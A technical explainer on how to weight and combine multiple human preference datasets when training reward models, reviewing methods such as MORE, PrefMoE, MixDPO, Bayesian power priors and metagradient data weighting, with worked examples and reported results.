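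The model's design, rather than the data, determines which explanation it learns. A large network can recognise the kind of prompt, and the penalty discourages departures from the shared part, so training will favour the second explanation even if the first is true. A model whose shared part ignores the prompt can only learn the first. To find out which is right, the team needs both groups to label some of the same pairs, as in the exchange experiment above. A few hundred common pairs would help. With an even split and 400 pairs that differ in tone, each group's effect has a standard error of 0.1, small enough to tell +0.30 from −0.40.

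### MORE: changing the weights during training

An early attempt to learn what datasets share is MORE (multi-objective reward learning), from Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, the later version of their study of training on one dataset and testing on another. They write the reward as a shared score plus a "reward drift" particular to each dataset. But MORE trains a single score and keeps no separate record of the drifts, so a developer can't add one back for a particular group. It tries to keep them out by reweighting the datasets:

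loss = sum of λᵢ × (Bradley-Terry loss on dataset i), where the λᵢ are at least zero and sum to one

Simply mixing the datasets weights them by size, as explained earlier. MORE recalculates the weights for every batch, which contains 16 comparisons from each of five datasets. It first computes each dataset's gradient, the change in the reward head's weights that would reduce that dataset's loss fastest. It then chooses the λᵢ that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

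λ = the weights that minimise |sum of λᵢ × gradient i|²

For example, suppose two datasets have gradients of (3, 1) and (−1, 1), where the first number concerns informality and the second relevance. Equal weights give (1, 1), so the model learns to reward both. The shortest combination has weights of ¼ and ¾ and equals (0, 1). The model then learns to reward relevance, as both datasets imply, and nothing about informality.

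The method can put all the weight on one dataset even when the datasets agree on the direction. If the gradients are (0, 3) and (0, 1), for example, the shortest combination uses only the second. A gradient can be small because the model already predicts the dataset well or, early in training, because the labels are nearly random and the changes from different pairs cancel. Zeng and colleagues describe the weights as reducing the drift, but they calculate the weights from the whole gradient, because nothing in the data separates the drift from the shared score.

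They tested MORE on the same five datasets as in the earlier version. The accuracies here are plain averages over the five test sets, and a lower calibration error is better:

| Base model | Accuracy, separate models | Accuracy, mixed data | Accuracy, MORE | Calibration error, mixed data | Calibration error, MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.046 | 0.037 |
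| Llama 2 7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.056 | 0.050 |

MORE hardly changed accuracy, and with the largest model it was slightly less accurate than simple mixing. It consistently improved calibration, though by less as the models grew. The improvement came partly from smaller differences between scores. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a standard way to get the same effect, but the researchers did not compare MORE with it.

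Rescaling can't explain all of the benefit, however, because MORE also did better in a test that depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling by a constant doesn't change. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of four responses and trained a language model on the picks. GPT-4 preferred the language model trained with MORE in 44% to 45% of comparisons and the one trained with the mixed-data reward model in 32% to 34%.

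MORE was better calibrated than separate models on Helpful and Harmless, but worse on the other three datasets. Zeng and colleagues explain this by saying that all five datasets share preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. That is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that a model trained on Harmless got nearly two thirds of the Helpful comparisons wrong.

Their results also suggest that larger models need less help with mixed data. At 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, one model trained on all the data already matched five separate models. If it did so by recognizing which dataset each prompt came from, its accuracy on those datasets is weak evidence of how it would treat a group of users whose prompts it can't match to a dataset.

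Averaging the scores of the five separate models did much worse, with accuracies between 53% and 58%. Some of the models' preferences are opposite, and models trained separately don't score on the same scale, so the model with the most extreme scores can dominate the average.

### PrefMoE: routing between several scores

A mixture of experts contains several small models, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one contributes. In Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, four experts each score a sequence of movements by a simulated robot. The overall score is a weighted sum:

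score = sum of (router's weight for expert k × expert k's score)

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty when the average weights of the experts are unequal. Without the penalty, the router soon sent everything to one expert.

Yuan and colleagues trained robot controllers on the learned scores and compared them with controllers trained on scores from the same network with a single expert. In six locomotion tasks, with labels from 100 crowdworkers, the average score rose from 77.4 with the single expert to 84.3, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. In two maze tasks, it rose from 48.6 to 55.0. In five manipulation tasks, the success rate rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%. It fell from 80.8% to 74.7% for opening a door, and a much simpler model did best at closing a window. Yuan and colleagues write that the single expert won on one of the mazes, but their table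 shows the opposite.

The advantage was negligible when ten people supplied the labels and grew as the researchers added people without adding pairs. The mixture of four experts was also more robust to label errors. When the researchers flipped a further 30% of the labels, it kept 88% of its score, while the single expert kept 74%.

The router receives only the robot's movements, not who labelled them, so these results don't show that the experts represent different raters. If one rater prefers the first of two movements and another prefers the second, the model makes the same prediction for both raters. It can learn that people judge walking and falling by different criteria, but not that two people judge the same walk differently. A language reward model could represent such disagreements if its router also received the dataset's name or the rater's identity, although it would be no easier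 to separate differences between raters from differences between prompts. The researchers haven't tested PrefMoE on text, and movements are much less varied than conversations.

### MixDPO: a distribution of preference strengths

MixDPO, by Imai and colleagues, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the probability that a rater picks the better response depends on the score difference times a fixed strength, β. This strength is one over the noise scale s from the earlier discussion of noisy raters. MixDPO instead draws β from a distribution, which it learns during training, and averages over it:

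loss = −ln (average over β of 1 / (1 + exp(−β × score difference)))

Suppose the score difference is 20. With β fixed at 0.1, the model predicts that raters will pick the higher-scored response 88% of the time. If β is 0.02 for half of the choices and 0.18 for the other half, its average is still 0.1, but the predicted share falls to 79%. The loss from a label favoring the lower-scored response then falls from 2.13 to 1.54. Such labels therefore have less influence on the model, much as distant datasets do in the t model for outliers.

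Imai and colleagues tried two families of distribution, log-normal and gamma. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answer to that of a model without preference training:

| Dataset and base model | Standard DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
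| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version was never worse than standard DPO and took only 2% longer to train. But the only statistically significant gains were with Pythia-2.8B, for both versions on PRISM and for the gamma version on Community Alignment. The gamma version did significantly worse on HH-RLHF, by 11 and 17 points. Imai and colleagues argue that the method reverts to a fixed strength when preferences are uniform, and the learned spread did shrink on HH-RLHF. But if that were the only effect, the gamma version should have matched standard DPO there. The average strength can also change during training, while standard DPO kept it at 0.1, so some of the gains and losses may come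 from a different average and not from the spread.

The researchers suggest using the learned spread to measure how varied a dataset's preferences are. The spread was generally widest for Community Alignment and narrowest for HH-RLHF. But careless clicking could also widen it, because it describes how consistently raters follow one common ranking.

MixDPO can't represent opposite tastes because β is always positive, so opposite tastes cancel as they do in ordinary pooled training. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences and not their direction. The economic choice models they draw on can represent both, because those models let each feature's coefficient vary and change sign.

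## Weighting data by performance on a trusted target set

A trusted target set is a small, carefully labelled set of comparisons that represents the judgements a company cares about. A team that has one can measure more directly whether a dataset helps with those judgements, and give more weight to the data that help a reward model predict the target set. The weights discussed so far don't show whether a dataset helps in this way, because they depend on the training datasets themselves, for example on their size, their precision or how far their results are from the others'.

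### Borrowing from earlier trials

Medical researchers face a similar choice when a new trial is small and older trials of the treatment exist. The new trial plays the part of the target set, and the question is how much to borrow from the older ones. A power prior, described in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, raises the likelihood of the older data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior for the effect ∝ (likelihood of the older data)^a₀ × initial prior

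Setting a₀ to 0 ignores the older data, and setting it to 1 pools them with the new data. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes this weighting as adding a₀ × n₀ patients from an older study with n₀ patients.

Suppose a trusted set has 400 pairs that differ in tone, and the informal response wins 170 of them, or 42.5%. Dataset A from the earlier example has about 10,000 such pairs, and the informal response wins 5,740. With a₀ = 0.1, A counts as about 1,000 pairs, adding 574 wins and 426 losses. The informal response then wins 744 of 1,400 pairs, or 53%, so A reverses the trusted set's result even at a tenth of its size.

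A fixed a₀ discounts agreeing and conflicting data equally. Dynamic methods borrow less when the sources conflict. One of them, described in *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors*, estimates the power from the data. Another is the robust mixture prior:

prior = w × (prior from the older data) + (1 − w) × (vague prior)

The analyst chooses w in advance, and the new data then update it:

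updated w = w × f₁ / (w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₀)

Here f₁ is the probability density of the new result under the prior from the older data, and f₀ is its density under the vague prior. If the prior from the older data predicted the new result badly, f₁ is small and the analysis gives those data little weight.

The table combines the trusted set, whose effect is −0.30 with a standard error of 0.1, with each of the five datasets in turn. The initial w is 50%, and the vague prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

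| Dataset | Its effect | Full pooling | Power prior, a₀ = 0.1 | Mixture prior | Updated w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.36 | 86% |
| C | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 | 86% |
| B | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 61% |
| E | +0.20 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.30 | 0.02% |
| A | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.13 | −0.30 | below 0.001% |

The mixture prior borrows almost nothing from A and E, however large they are. It works less well for B, which differs from the trusted set by about two standard errors, too little to rule out chance. B therefore still moves the estimate from −0.30 to −0.18. The mixture prior measures a dataset's distance from the trusted set, whereas the robust models for outliers measure its distance from the other datasets.

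According to *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, borrowing older data typically can't make a trial more likely to detect a real effect if the trial must also strictly limit false positives. The benefit of borrowing depends on a judgement that the older data are relevant. The FDA made such a judgement for two diabetes drugs. It accepted analyses that borrowed from adult trials to assess the drugs in children because its reviewers considered the disease similar enough in both groups.

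The FDA published draft guidance on these methods in January 2026. Its summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), tells companies to specify and justify the prior in the protocol. In the *Guidance Recap Podcast*, FDA statistician James Travis adds that companies should review all relevant sources and not leave out evidence that casts doubt on the drug. A team working with preference data could likewise name its target set and all candidate datasets in its protocol.

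### Learning a weight for every comparison

A power prior usually gives each dataset a single weight. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give one to each comparison:

weighted loss = sum of wᵢ × (Bradley-Terry loss on comparison i)

They train a reward model on this weighted loss and measure the model's average loss on the target set. The best weights minimize this target loss after training.

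To find them, they start with every weight at 1 and calculate the *metagradient*, which is how much the target loss after training would change if each comparison counted slightly more. They then adjust the weights and train again:

new weight = the larger of 0 and (old weight − step size × metagradient)

One training step shows why this works. Suppose the target loss falls fastest when two of the model's parameters move in the direction (2, 1). Training on one comparison moves them in the direction (1, 1). The dot product of the two directions is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which is positive, so giving this comparison more weight lowers the target loss. Training on another comparison moves the parameters in the direction (−1, 0). The dot product of this direction with (2, 1) is −2, so that comparison should get less weight.

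Over many steps, a comparison's effect also depends on what the model learns afterwards, so the calculation has to work backwards through training. Driss and colleagues usually do this for segments of 5% to 10% of a training run and update the data weights after each segment. Looking only one step ahead worked much worse. *Less is More* (2026), which studies how to mix sources of text for pretraining, also argues for fewer updates over a longer horizon.

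Separate weights are no use for comparisons that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a rule that calculates a weight from the text:

weight = ln(1 + exp(a · embedding + b))

The embedding is a list of 4,608 numbers: 1,536 for the prompt and 1,536 for each of the two responses. The rule multiplies it by a learned list of coefficients, a, and adds a learned constant, b. The outer formula keeps the weight positive. The rule has only 4,609 learned numbers but performed about as well as 45,000 separate weights. However, its inputs don't include the dataset or the rater, so identical comparisons get the same weight even if one dataset's raters are more reliable than another's.

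### Experiments on LMArena votes

The main training set contained 155,577 votes from LMArena visitors. One target set, called STEM, consisted of preferences about mathematics, science and code. Some came from annotators with relevant qualifications and others from checks of mathematical correctness. Driss and colleagues used 6,796 of these pairs to learn the weights and another 6,796 to test the result.

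A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters had a test loss of 0.663 when every vote counted equally and 0.557 with learned weights, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The geometric mean probability that the model gave to the annotators' choice rose from 51.5% to 57.3%. The unweighted votes were thus almost useless for this purpose, while the weighted ones were moderately useful. The reported results are losses rather than accuracies, and a loss can fall because a model becomes less overconfident, even if it doesn't rank more pairs correctly.

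Selection methods instead use the target set to score each training comparison by its estimated effect on the target loss, then discard the lowest-scoring ones. In a separate run, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, while the best of three such methods, TRAK, reached 0.619 by keeping 90% of the votes. Weighting also had a lower loss on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033.

Keeping only a tenth of the votes made the reward models far worse than guessing, with losses between 1.02 and 1.76 across the three methods. One of the methods, TracIn, kept mostly votes for the shorter response. These made up 81% of its selection but only 40% of all votes, so its reward model may have learned to favour short answers.

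Weighting takes more computation. On a set of about 77,000 votes, it needed 58 GPU-hours to match or beat every other method that used the same amount of computation or less. A team with fewer GPU-hours available would have done better with selection.

The next experiments used Expert, a set of LMArena votes on difficult, specialised prompts, as the target. The researchers added 10,000 votes that LMArena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity to the training data. These votes worsened the results of unweighted training, especially when they made up a large share of the data, and weighting reversed the decline in almost all cases. The weights on the bot votes fell during training, although the method had no information about which votes came from bots.

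The researchers also combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which agrees with the human voters 68% of the time. Adding the Gemini labels without weighting gave a worse reward model than the human votes alone, but the weighted combination gave a better one than either source alone. The researchers did not report results for the simpler method of counting each human vote 2.4 times, which would give the two sources equal total weight.

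If trusted labels are scarce, a team has to decide whether to train on them or use them to set the weights. With about 33,000 human votes and up to 6,796 STEM pairs, reserving 250 pairs to set the weights and training on the rest worked best at every budget, including against using all the pairs for either purpose. No other split was reported.

Weights learned with the small model also helped reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without further search. The text-based rule, learned on 45,000 votes and 5,000 STEM pairs, still helped when the researchers applied it to all 155,577 votes. Part of the gain may have come from simply giving the STEM pairs more weight. *Domain2Vec* (2025), which studied pretraining text, likewise found that the best mixture depended on the validation set but hardly changed between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

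The target can be a ranking of language models instead of a loss on comparisons. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights so that the reward model's average scores would rank language models in the same order as human votes did. On models held out from training, the rank correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.63. In nine other splits, the median correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Training the reward model directly on the ranking gave only 0.33, so the ranking was useful for choosing the data but not as a training loss.

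### Faults in the target set

A model trained on data weighted this way inherits the biases of the target set. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, a related method recovers the same optimum as training on unlimited data labeled the way the trusted set is. The paper assumes the trusted set's labels are clean, but the algebra is the same if they aren't.

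For example, informal responses win 57.4% of the pairs in dataset A and 42.5% in the trusted set. If each formal win in A counts 1.82 times as much as an informal win, the weighted informal win rate is also 42.5%. This match is no evidence that the trusted set is right, because if careless or unrepresentative raters had produced a rate of 70% there, counting each informal win in A 1.73 times would match that too.

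A label can get a low weight without being wrong. If the target set covers STEM, an honest vote about a poem may get little weight because it doesn't help predict preferences about code. Publishing these weights as quality scores would mislead anyone using the data for a different purpose.

The target loss also doesn't depend on how the model treats anything missing from the target set. If the STEM pairs contain no harmful requests, the weights can change how the model treats refusals without affecting the target loss. Even features that are present may be too rare to guide the weights. If 50 of the 250 target pairs differ in tone, the estimated effect of informality has a standard error of 0.28, which is too large to distinguish an effect of −0.30 from one of +0.20.

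The method can also overfit, because it fits 155,577 separate weights to only 3,000 target pairs. With Expert as the target, Driss and colleagues found that the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones fitted the target set at the expense of the test set. The same happened in some of their experiments with bot votes. They used a separate set of 100 pairs to decide when to stop. Accuracy on that set has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between stopping points are hard to detect.

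Their theoretical results also suggest when weighting can't help. They analyse a simplified version for linear regression, in which an ideal procedure picks the best subset of the training data. If half the training labels share a systematic error and the other half are correct, the procedure finds enough correct ones. But if all the labels are correct and the target has the same distribution as the training data, no subset does better than the full training set. The first result depends on some labels being correct, so it doesn't help with an error that every dataset shares.

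The people using the method have to decide whose judgement the target set should represent. The name "Expert" refers to the difficulty of the prompts rather than to the voters, who are still LMArena's visitors. A company with several groups of users could use a target set for each. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) learns weights for reward-model datasets against several validation sets at once. It looks for weightings where improving the result on one set would worsen it on another. Someone still has to choose among these weightings, and in the paper, giving priority to one objective lowered the loss for that objective.

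### Simple ways to mix datasets

Learned weights are only worth their cost if they beat simple ones. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, trained language models directly on mixtures of preference datasets. They compared weighting the datasets by size with weighting them equally, and with an adaptive method of their own. The figures are average scores on benchmarks for helpfulness, coding and avoiding toxic text, as relevant to each mixture:

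| Datasets | Best single dataset | Weighted by size | Equal weights | AutoMixAlign, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, CodeUltraFeedback | 38.8 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 |
| UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF | 45.2 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, CodeUltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF | 47.0 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 |

Neither simple rule is reliably better. Equal weights gained 4 points in the second mixture and lost 6 in the third, mainly because coding got worse. In the first mixture, training on either dataset alone worked better than combining them by either rule, and both combinations scored below the untrained starting model's 36.1. A team should therefore include the single-dataset models in its comparison.

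The adaptive method was best in all three cases, though only by 0.6 points in the second. It trains a specialist model on each dataset, then trains one general model, giving more weight to whichever dataset has the largest gap between the general model's loss and the specialist's. This takes about twice as many training steps as simple mixing and needs no target set. However, it weights every dataset as if it were worth matching, so it would put extra weight on reproducing a corrupt dataset's labels.

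A simple mixture of data can be hard to improve on. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that nearly uniform random sampling of 100,000 prompts was a strong starting point for the model's preference data. More data did not always help, and adding prompts from one domain did not consistently improve results in that domain.

With a fixed amount of data, variety can matter more than the exact weights. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from their counselling dataset PsyCoPref, from the general dataset HelpSteer2, or half from each:

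| Training data | Accuracy on PsyCoPref | Calibration error | Accuracy on RewardBench | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyCoPref | 96.3% | 0.042 | 74.5% | 0.127 |
| Half and half | 95.8% | 0.047 | 89.6% | 0.037 |
| HelpSteer2 | 85.5% | 0.019 | 88.8% | 0.038 |

Compared with training on PsyCoPref alone, the even mixture scored half a point lower on counselling and 15 points higher on RewardBench. The PsyCoPref test is fairly easy because it uses GPT-4o's ratings and leaves out close calls. These two datasets also complement each other, unlike datasets with opposite preferences.

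### Checking a weighted reward model

A random test split is too lenient, since it contains the same raters, response models and often the same prompts as the training data. A stricter test leaves out a whole dataset. The team trains the model, learns the weights and decides when to stop without that dataset, then tests the model on it, and repeats this for each dataset.

The team first has to remove overlaps. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) converted prompts to lower case, standardised the spacing and removed pairs from its final test set that matched data it had used earlier. This removed 2,245 of 24,806 test pairs, or 9%. Before this step, 89% of the test pairs came from UltraFeedback or a variant of it, so the paper also repeated its analysis with equal weight for each family of related datasets. A team should likewise leave out all derivatives of a dataset together.

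The target set needs the same treatment. The STEM pairs came from two sources, so another useful test would be to learn the weights from the qualified annotators' preferences and test the model on the mathematical ones. A good result would show that the weights capture something about STEM and not just one source's way of labelling.

Low accuracy on a held-out dataset may mean that its raters want something different, rather than that the weights are bad. The team can compare the weighted model's accuracy with that of a model trained on the held-out dataset itself and that of an unweighted model. If weighting for STEM lowers accuracy on a held-out safety dataset from 67% to 55%, the weighting has a side effect that the target loss didn't show.

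Accuracy and calibration should appear separately for each source. In the table above, the HelpSteer2 model was the least accurate on PsyCoPref but the best calibrated, and an average over both test sets would hide this. When measuring calibration, Shen and colleagues include each pair in both orders, because if the chosen response always came first, every prediction above 50% would be correct by definition.

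Finally, the team should repeat the evaluation with the datasets weighted by size, weighted equally, and left out one at a time. It should also relearn the weights from each half of the target set. Across these runs, it should compare the decisions that depend on the scores, such as which of two responses the model prefers for each prompt in a fixed set. If the two halves lead to different choices about tone, the target set is too small to settle that question, and the team needs more trusted comparisons that differ in tone.
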